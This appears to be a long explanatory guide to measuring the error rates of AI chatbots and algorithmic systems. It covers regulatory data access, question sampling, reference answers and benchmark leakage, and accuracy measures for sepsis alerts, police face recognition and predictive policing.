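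It isn't clear, though, that a ChatGPT answer is "publicly accessible". Unlike a post on X, which anyone can read, it doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and normally only that person sees it. The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by reading the word narrowly. It is also unclear how far the designation reaches beyond ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment.

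The internal-data route could be more valuable. A vetted researcher might ask Google for the sample of real searches that Oumi lacked. But the process has been slow since it opened in October 2025. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own request in *If at first you don’t succeed*.

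Access depends largely on the Irish regulator, because most of the designated companies have their EU base in Ireland. The regulator published guidance in February 2026 but had not yet used its power to order access when the law firm Matheson reviewed the process later that year. Requests about ChatGPT would probably go to the same regulator, since OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

One of the first requests for vetted access, made by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch in 2025, concerned Google's AI Overviews. It sought data on traffic to other websites, not on how often Overviews are wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* does mention one error, an Overview that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but the announcement they link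 to only describes the request.

The EU's AI Act gives powers to the Commission rather than to outside researchers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models to check compliance with the Act or investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and request access through an API or to the source code. The rules for these models cover matters such as documentation, copyright, safety testing and security, but set no maximum error rate for a chatbot's everyday answers. The Act does have accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it leaves providers to measure and declare the accuracy themselves.

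### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Its law resembles California's SB 53, which focuses on severe risks and on what developers do to control them. If the auditors keep to that focus, they might confirm that a company follows its safety procedures but never check whether its chatbot gives correct answers.

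## Choosing the questions and establishing the correct answers

An auditor with access to a chatbot still has to decide which questions the error rate should describe. "How often does ChatGPT get voting rules wrong?" is too vague to test. A testable version is "How often does the free version of ChatGPT give a wrong answer when Arizona voters ask it, in English, how to cast a ballot in November 2026?" All the questions that fit this description make up the population, from which the auditor ideally draws a random sample.

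The auditor also has to decide whether to count every request or count each distinct question once. Suppose 10,000 voters ask when Election Day is and one asks how to vote from a ship. A chatbot that answers only the Election Day question correctly scores 99.99% if the auditor counts every request, but 50% if the auditor counts each distinct question once. The first score measures how often voters get a correct answer, and the second measures how much of the subject the chatbot gets right.

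### How the mix of questions changes the score

In 2026 Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms, tested 18 AI models on questions about money. On average they passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions and 12% of the time on the hard ones, according to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. If a test contained only these two kinds of question, its result would be:

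overall accuracy = (share of easy questions × 54%) + (share of hard questions × 12%)

| Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 16% |

The mix of easy and hard questions in a test can decide which of two systems scores higher. Suppose system A gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and system B gets 80% and 50%. If nine questions in ten are easy, A scores higher, by 84% to 77%, but if half are easy, B does, by 65% to 60%.

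If users rarely ask hard questions, a sample that matches real use may contain too few of them to measure the system's accuracy on them. It then makes sense for the auditor to ask extra hard questions and, when calculating overall accuracy, to weight the easy and hard groups by their shares of real use. Often nobody outside the company knows those shares. In that case, the auditor can publish the accuracy for each group, and readers can apply their own weights.

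### Search logs and public benchmarks

A random sample of user requests from the provider's log would be the most direct evidence of how often users get wrong answers. An auditor would have to exclude requests that have no checkable answer, such as a request for a poem, and report how many there were.

Outsiders without the log use substitutes. The trending searches that Xu and colleagues put to Google were real, but trending searches over-represent whatever is in the news. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of factual tests for language models. The tests include questions that "reflect interest shown by many users", but only those that models found difficult. This filter removes popular questions that every model answers correctly, so a score on the remaining questions doesn't measure accuracy on popular questions in general.

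With a public benchmark such as SimpleQA, an auditor can compare systems on identical questions, or compare one system with its later versions. The score doesn't measure the error rate in everyday use, and this was the stronger part of Google's objection to Oumi's test. The mix of topics in a benchmark can also be odd. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that knew all those dates would score about 2.75 points higher than an otherwise identical model that knew none.

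Choosing questions because particular models fail on them can also be unfair to those models. When Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA down to the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, they favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Of the 13 models they then ran on both sets, only GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored significantly lower on the new set, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. The selection probably explains part of that drop, though the newer Gemini models' scores didn't fall significantly.

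### Passages from known documents

An auditor who starts from a document avoids much of the work of finding correct answers. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools this way in February 2025 and published the results a month later in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its researchers chose 20 news publishers, drew ten articles at random from each and picked an excerpt from every article by hand. They gave each excerpt to all eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers already knew the correct answers to all 1,600 queries (20 × 10 × 8).

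Futurism reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT attempted all 200 excerpts and got 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong. Copilot declined 104 of its 200 and got 66 of the other 96 completely wrong, which is 69% of the answers it attempted but 33% of all its queries.

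TechSpot summarised this as AI search engines being "inaccurate 60 percent of the time", which is much broader than the test supports. Few people paste a paragraph of news into a chatbot to find out where it came from, and the researchers acknowledge that their design may not reflect typical use. They wanted a task that an ordinary search engine does easily, so they used only excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results. The test therefore shows that AI tools often failed where Google succeeded, but not how much better Google is at the task in general, because the researchers left out any excerpt on which Google would have failed.

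The choice of publishers also affects the percentage. Some of the 20 publishers blocked the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, while others had licensing deals with the companies. The researchers expected a tool that couldn't reach an article to report this. But tools that guess would have done worse if the sample had included more publishers that block crawlers. Each publisher's results are based on ten excerpts. ChatGPT identified only one of the ten from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI.

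The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (May 2026) repeated the figures and added that they "have not improved". It cited later studies, but those used other news questions, so they can't show whether the figures have improved. That would require testing the same excerpts again, or new ones chosen in the same way.

Testers can also use documents to test reading and searching separately. Jan Spörer, a doctoral student at the University of St. Gallen, wrote 2,878 questions with answers about 480 companies' annual reports and found that models were good at interpreting information but poor at finding it. This result applies to questions about similar documents and doesn't show how well the models advise someone who has no document to start from.

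### Questions written by experts

Experts know which mistakes are serious and what a complete answer must contain. Their questions can show how well a system handles the situations they chose, but not how often the public faces them.

In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, tested six models on questions about voting in ten American states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes 15 ordinary questions for each state, written after consulting current and former election officials, and five leading questions that contain false or misleading claims. ISD put every question to every model once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. It tested five of the six models through an API with web search switched on, so most of the results describe the models rather than the apps that voters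 use.

On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. The overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55% in Spanish, mostly because more answers left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline.

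The remaining 29% in English does not measure an American voter's chance of getting a flawed answer, because ISD picked states with recent rule changes, ongoing lawsuits or past election controversies, and eight of the 15 questions were about state-specific matters. The average also gives Utah the same weight as Texas, which has many more voters. The gap between English and Spanish is more reliable, because both figures come from the same states, questions and models.

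ISD's results also depended on whether the question mentioned the relevant rule. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but officials still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature. Of the 36 responses to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a matching signature was enough. Someone who has never heard of the rule can't ask about it directly, so a test that uses only precise questions may overstate a chatbot's performance.

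The population being sampled includes the people asking as well as their questions. ISD started each query with no chat history. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a similar test in early 2026, with 402 responses in three states. One of the Google accounts used in that test had a history of browsing election-sceptic material.

ISD also asked leading questions to see whether the models would agree with a user's false claim. The models rejected the claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones. Questions meant to provoke an error can show that it happens and how often under that provocation, but they don't give a rate for ordinary use, so an auditor shouldn't average their results with those from other questions. Combining ISD's English results for leading and ordinary questions would give a success rate of about 76%, which describes no actual group of voters. The models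 did better on the leading questions, probably because journalists and fact-checkers had already written at length about many of the claims. ISD warns that newer or more local falsehoods may be harder.

### What "57% wrong" means in the financial test

For *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn's staff wrote 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages, debt and tax. They put each question to 18 models five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. Excluding a model that had since been retired, the models failed 57% of the time on average. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, failed 39% of the time.

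The headline in Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* suggests that more than half of the answers contained something false. But to pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Randall reports the kinds of failure as shares of all failures:

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
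|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |

The first two rows are omissions, and they make up 32 of the 57 percentage points. An omission can cost a taxpayer money, for instance if they never learn of a deadline. But whether an omission counts as a failure depends on the list of required points, and more answers fail when the list is longer. Saturn also benefits commercially if advisers distrust general-purpose chatbots. Outsiders would need to check the lists before accepting that every omission deserved a fail.

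The average gives each of the 17 models the same weight, however many people use it. If nine in ten people who asked such questions used a free model, and the models in each group were equally popular, the failure rate for users would be about 62%. That rate would still apply only to Saturn's questions, which nobody has shown to match what people ask.

### How auditors make reference answers

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had one person write each question and answer, with a link to a supporting page. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched, the sources came from at least two websites, and the second person agreed that the question had a single answer that would not change.

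A third person then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The grader was mistaken in 15 of these cases. In another 13, the third person had left out part of the answer or misread a source. Mistakes like these could have ended up in the answer key if one person had written the reference answers alone. The other 28 cases revealed real faults in the questions or reference answers, and the estimate of 3% is based on these.

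Two people can still make the same mistake if they read the same page, or different pages that copied from each other. Primary sources help, which for a voting rule are the statute, any court rulings on it, and the election office's website. ISD used official sources for its reference answers and checked reporting on lawsuits and new legislation, but it also advises election officials to look for outdated pages and PDFs on their own sites. An auditor, like a chatbot, could copy an old rule from one of those pages.

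The reference answers should also be independent of the system being tested. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), in October the company connected ChatGPT in the United States to voting information compiled by the organisation Democracy Works. If an auditor took the reference answers from the same data, any mistake ChatGPT repeated from it would be marked correct.

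#### Dates and places

Every reference answer needs a date and a jurisdiction. In ISD's test, all the models except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters whose signature officials can't verify. A full record of the correct answer might look like this:

- Question: how long does an Arizona voter have to resolve a signature problem on a mail ballot?
- Answer: five calendar days after Election Day, which means until 8 November 2026.
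- Source: House Bill 2785, with a saved copy and the date on which someone checked it.
- Valid for: the November 2026 election in Arizona. The rule is temporary and covers only the 2024 to 2026 election cycles.
- Outdated answer to watch for: five business days, which would mean 10 November.

Someone who believed the outdated answer could miss the deadline by two days. An auditor who used the permanent statute and overlooked the temporary bill would have marked Gemini's correct answer as wrong and the other models' incorrect answers as right.

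Answer keys last longer when the questions ask only about facts that don't change. SimpleQA takes this approach, and the questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* are either timeless or tied to a date, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?" But a test built this way can't detect when a live system repeats something that used to be true, which is one of the most common failings of such systems. In ISD's test, 20% of DeepSeek's English answers to the ordinary questions were outdated.

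Questions whose answers depend on location cause similar problems. The consumer organisation Which? found that AI tools often failed to account for differences in the rules between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions. An auditor who asks such a question without naming a place has to decide whether the AI system should ask where the user lives, cover all the possibilities or assume the user lives where the query came from. Results from one country also may not apply in another. Randall presented Saturn's study to American financial advisers, but the reported errors concern British matters such as council tax and HMRC, the UK tax authority.

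#### Several answers, or none

Rewriting a vague question is often better than accepting more answers to it. Wei and colleagues note that "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with "Chicago" or with the name of a law firm, so SimpleQA's writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". If a precise question still has two correct answers, the key should list both. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at a Vancouver exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question asking for the year has two correct answers.

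Numerical questions need a range of acceptable answers. Haas and colleagues require exact answers for small counts, but allow roughly 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 passes. Fixed percentages can be too generous. For a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the range includes answers that are off by more than 100,000.

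Some questions have no settled answer. Reputable sources give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, and the answer to one of the EBU's questions, "Is Trump starting a trade war?", depended on what people meant by a trade war. The auditor can drop such a question, or require the answer to explain the disagreement and score that explanation separately. Answers to questions about what someone should do can depend on professional judgement. Saturn faulted models for telling people in debt to pay off the highest-interest debts before priority bills such as rent. That criticism is reasonable, because people who don't pay their rent can lose their home, but the reference answer should name the guidance that supports it.

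### What wrong reference answers do to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong reference answer, and a system truly gets 950 right. If the system is right on all 30, the auditor marks those answers wrong and the score is 92%. If instead the system gives the same 30 wrong answers as the reference, perhaps because both came from the same web page, the auditor marks them right and the score is 98%. The true error rate is 5%, but the measured rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

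If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system would score 97%. The same 3% matters much less for a weak system. A system that is right half the time would score between 47% and 53%, which still gives a fair idea of how good it is. As systems improve, mistakes in the key may make up a larger share of the errors that auditors count.

Auditors usually find bad reference answers by rechecking the responses they marked wrong. This would uncover all 30 bad reference answers in the 92% case above, because the affected responses are among the 80 marked wrong. It would uncover none in the 98% case, because the system's mistakes were marked right. Rechecking only the responses marked wrong can therefore raise a score but not lower it. To find errors in both directions, auditors also need to recheck a random sample of the responses marked right.

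Filtering for difficulty, by keeping only the questions that a good model is marked wrong on, raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. For example, suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer. If the model gets 40% of the 970 sound questions wrong and is marked wrong on all 30 faulty ones because it answers them correctly, the filtered set has 418 questions. About 7% of them are faulty, up from 3% in the original set.

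Something like this may have happened with SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues had already reduced the set to 1,218 questions, favoring hard ones, before they searched for conflicting sources. They then removed 145 of these, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That is four times the rate Wei and colleagues estimated. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Haas and colleagues used different checks and perhaps a stricter standard, but hard questions are probably bad more often than easy ones.

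Marking rules can affect scores even when no questions are removed. During Haas and colleagues' cleaning, the ranges for numerical answers accounted for 1.9 points of the rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, although the set stayed at 1,073 questions. The score combines the share of all questions the model got right with the share it got right of those it attempted. Since the model attempted nearly every question, the increase is equivalent to about 20 answers changing from wrong to right.

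In a test of several systems, one wrong reference answer affects the results for all of them. ISD put each of its 150 ordinary questions to six models in two languages, which gave 12 responses per question. Four of the questions each drew seven to nine outdated or inaccurate responses, about 30 of the roughly 270 in the test. Rechecking the reference answers to those four takes little time, and a mistake in one could have changed the marks for most of the models.

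### Leaked questions and secret ones

Once a test's questions and answers are on the web, a company may include them in training data, deliberately or not. Suppose a system answers 70% of new questions correctly, but its training data included the answers to a fifth of the test questions and it gets all of those right. Its score will be 76% (20% plus 70% of the remaining 80%).

A system with web search can also find the answers during the test. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models could use tools such as search, and recommend the set only for testing what a model can answer from memory. The models may have found the answers on ordinary web pages, since every question came with supporting links. But SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified are both available online, so an auditor who uses them to test a search product should check whether any page the product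 cites contains a copy of the dataset.

Publishing the questions, like showing them to a company before the test, also lets the company correct its answers to only those questions. ISD printed all its prompts in English and Spanish, so a repeat of its test with the same prompts might find few errors because companies had corrected those particular answers. OpenAI's connection to Democracy Works could improve answers to many questions ISD never asked. Testing whether it does would require new questions.

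For these reasons an auditor should keep some questions secret. However, outsiders can't check the reference answers to secret questions, and a secret answer key may contain as many mistakes as a public one. A reasonable compromise is to divide the questions at random before the test, publish one part with its answers and show the rest to an independent reviewer. Before collecting any answers, the auditor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret part, a short code computed from the text. Anyone who later receives the questions can compute the code again and confirm that the auditor didn't swap difficult questions for easy ones after seeing the results.

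To test a live product, the auditor has to send it the questions, which may then stay in the provider's logs. The provider doesn't receive the reference answers but can look most of them up. A secret set therefore gives the best protection the first time it is used, and later rounds need new questions written by the same rules. Repeating some old questions is still useful for comparison. If a system scores 92% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, and the gap is too large to be chance, the system has probably learned the old questions without improving as much on the subject.

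## Testing predictions and identifications: medical alerts, policing and face recognition

An auditor can check a chatbot's answer to a factual question as soon as it arrives, but checking a prediction takes longer. If hospital software warns that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the auditor has to wait to find out whether the patient does. To test face recognition, the auditor needs to know who is really in the picture. These tests therefore compare the system's output with later events or verified identities, and often only the hospital or police force that uses the system has this reference data.

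Most of these systems output a score, such as a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 or the similarity between two faces. The hospital or police force chooses a threshold and treats any score at or above it as an alert or a match. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so error rates are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

### Why most alerts can be false

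In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. They compared its scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals. This made them independent of the provider, Epic Systems, but not of the deployer. With the threshold at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
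|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Three measures come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that get an alert: 843 of 2,552, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of other cases that get no alert: 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct: 843 of 6,971, or 12%.

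Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because sepsis is uncommon. The model classified 80% of the stays correctly, but software that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

For the same reason, even good software can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 100 of 10,000 patients have the condition. The test flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 who don't have it, so only 8% of its alerts are correct. If 3,000 of the 10,000 had the condition, the PPV of the same test would be 79%. In general:

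PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A low PPV may be acceptable if checking an alert takes little effort and missing a case is dangerous. At a PPV of 12%, staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The stronger criticism of the Epic model is that doctors had already recognised most of the cases it caught. Of the patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

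### Error rates for different groups

A system with a low overall error rate can still work badly for a particular group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female, which is a different task from identifying a person. The test used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The researchers labelled each person's gender based on their name, title and appearance, and a dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels.

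The products misclassified between 6% and 12% of all the faces. Their error rates were 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. The European portraits tended to be of higher quality, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photos were more consistent. There, every face that Microsoft's product misclassified belonged to a darker-skinned woman.

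The tables use "positive predictive value" for the share of each group that the software classified correctly. For women, most researchers would call this sensitivity. The error rates are correct, but the figures in that column aren't comparable with positive predictive values from other studies.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test hadn't covered, misclassified the gender of 31% and 23% of these women. The three companies' improvement suggests that publicity helped, but the retest used the same portraits, so it can't show how much the products improved on other faces. Microsoft later announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that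 it would retire the features that infer gender, age and emotion.

### Thresholds in police face searches

British police search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, ran the test on the Cognitec software used for these searches.

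For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL used photos of 401 volunteers whose identities it could verify. It mixed one photo of each into about 180,000 custody photos and searched for the volunteers using their other photos. It also ran searches with the volunteer's own photo removed from the database, so any match had to be false.

| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black |
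|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The false match columns show the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one match. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The figure for all Black volunteers does not show this difference.

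The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. By NPL's figures, this implies a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The complaint has a basis, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in NPL's test removed every false match but also lost 7% of the correct ones.

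False matches are probably more common in real searches, because 19 million photos contain many more lookalikes than 180,000. If false matches rose in proportion to the number of photos, the 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. Police also often search with CCTV stills, while the volunteers' photos were mostly clear. But a trained operator and an investigating officer review potential matches, and NPL didn't test how many false ones they would reject.

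The Home Office bought a replacement from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that NPL found settings at which this software was highly accurate and showed no significant differences between groups. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate how forces used the old system. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only days before the results came out, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Cognitec said it had since reduced the bias. The police were using version 5.5 of its software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

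### When an alert changes the outcome

Some police departments use software to predict where crimes will happen and send patrols there. If officers visit and no crime occurs, the prediction may have been wrong, or the patrol may have deterred the crime. The news organisation The Markup faced this problem when it tested Geolitica, a crime prediction product formerly called PredPol.

*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that The Markup's journalists found the software's predictions in unsecured cloud storage and obtained crime reports and patrol records from the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. The software had made 23,760 predictions between February and December 2018, and the journalists excluded the 129 for which an officer had visited the area. This method worked only because Plainfield's police rarely used the software, since following it closely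 would have left few predictions to test.

A prediction counted as correct if the police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the predicted place during the predicted shift. Of the 5,722 predictions for robbery and aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were correct. About 0.1% of the burglary predictions were correct.

These percentages are PPVs, and they could not have been high because Geolitica made 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the types it predicted. If each of the 336 crimes had matched exactly one prediction, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct. Sensitivity, the share of crimes that the software predicted, is more informative. It was 10% (34 of 336), which The Markup called slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The Markup didn't test a map of earlier crimes, which would be a better comparison because crime clusters in a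 few places that officers already know.

Shortly before The Markup published its results, Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of 2023, so publication did not cause the closure. Another company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the code for the prediction model.

In hospitals, an alert can make a model look better or worse than it is. If a doctor responds with antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful alert counts as a false alarm. But many studies define sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert that prompts those orders can help cause a patient without sepsis to be recorded as having it, which makes the alert look correct. Running the software in "silent" mode, where it records scores but shows them to nobody, avoids both problems.

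### Missing and biased records

Auditors often know the outcomes only for people a system flagged. In 2024–25, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition cameras were correct, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs British MPs. That is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 99.5%. PPV does not measure how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert, so the system's sensitivity could be high or low.

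Volunteers solve this problem, because the auditor knows when each of them passes the camera. In 2022, 401 volunteers walked through the crowds at five live police deployments, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later ran Corsight's software on the video. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the software recognised 89% of the volunteers' passes. NPL estimates that, with a watchlist of 18,000 people, the software would raise a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by who weren't on the list. This estimate is rough because NPL scaled it down from a test with a much larger watchlist, in which only three volunteers set off false alerts.

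The PPV would depend on how many people in the crowd were on the watchlist. If 57,000 people walked past and ten of them were on the watchlist, the system would raise about nine correct alerts and ten false ones. If 100 were on the watchlist, it would raise 89 correct alerts and still ten false ones.

Crime records omit crimes that nobody reports. The Markup cites a 2019 government report which found that only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police, so some of the Geolitica predictions counted as wrong may have been right. Records can also arrive late or stop early. Plainfield's crime reports dropped off sharply at the end of December 2018 for unclear reasons, so The Markup ended its test on December 18 to avoid counting predictions as wrong because reports were missing.

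Medical records have their own biases. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

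### Different hospitals and different ways of counting

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at all of them. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

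| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A hospital can't safely copy another's sepsis alert threshold. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have caught well under 60% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest specificity but a lower positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

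The 60% sensitivity at Michigan also excludes patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases there, and counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity to about 42%.

Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two using data from three hospitals near Boston, where the second version was running silently. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every correct one. When they checked hourly whether the score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the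 AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. The hourly results are closer to what nurses and doctors would experience, since the model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

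## Putting the questions to the live system

Once the questions and reference answers are ready, an auditor can type the questions into the chatbot's website or app by hand, send them through the API, or use software that operates the website as a person would. The auditor can also hold earlier conversations on test accounts, so that the chatbot has a history to draw on when it answers.

| Method | Cost and scale | Closeness to what users see | Typical failures |
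|---|---|---|---|
| Typing by hand | Mostly labour; hundreds of questions | High | Copying mistakes, too few repeats |
| API | Cheap and fast; many thousands | Lowest | Search left off, no memory or hidden instructions |
| Automated website | Programming and upkeep; thousands | High, but usually on a blank account | Rate limits, blocked software, truncated answers |
| Test accounts with histories | Weeks of preparation; a few accounts | Includes the effects of memory | Usage limits, unrealistic histories |

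### By hand or by software

Typing prompts by hand needs no special software and tests the product itself. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) put 720 prompts to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, through the phone app. They created a new account and cleared the chat after every prompt. Working in the app let them ask about the product on the screen. Rufus correctly answered "is this jacket machine washable?", but when they asked in African American English ("this here jacket machine washable?"), it replied with links to other jackets.

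Researchers testing Rufus got the same response whenever they repeated a prompt, so they asked each one only once. Most chatbots' answers vary, and repeating every question to account for this multiplies the work. Long conversations take even more time. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants held 28 conversations of 20 turns each on ChatGPT's website, pasting in messages from another AI model that played a troubled user. It took 560 rounds of copying and pasting to test 14 opening messages once on each of two models.

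Software can open a browser, enter the question and save the reply, as Oumi's did with AI Overviews. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used this method to collect about 36,000 answers from the websites of four chatbots. But rate limits slow this down. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) sent at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours after hitting a limit. At that rate, one run through SimpleQA would take about 87 hours, compared with 144 by hand, and software can run overnight.

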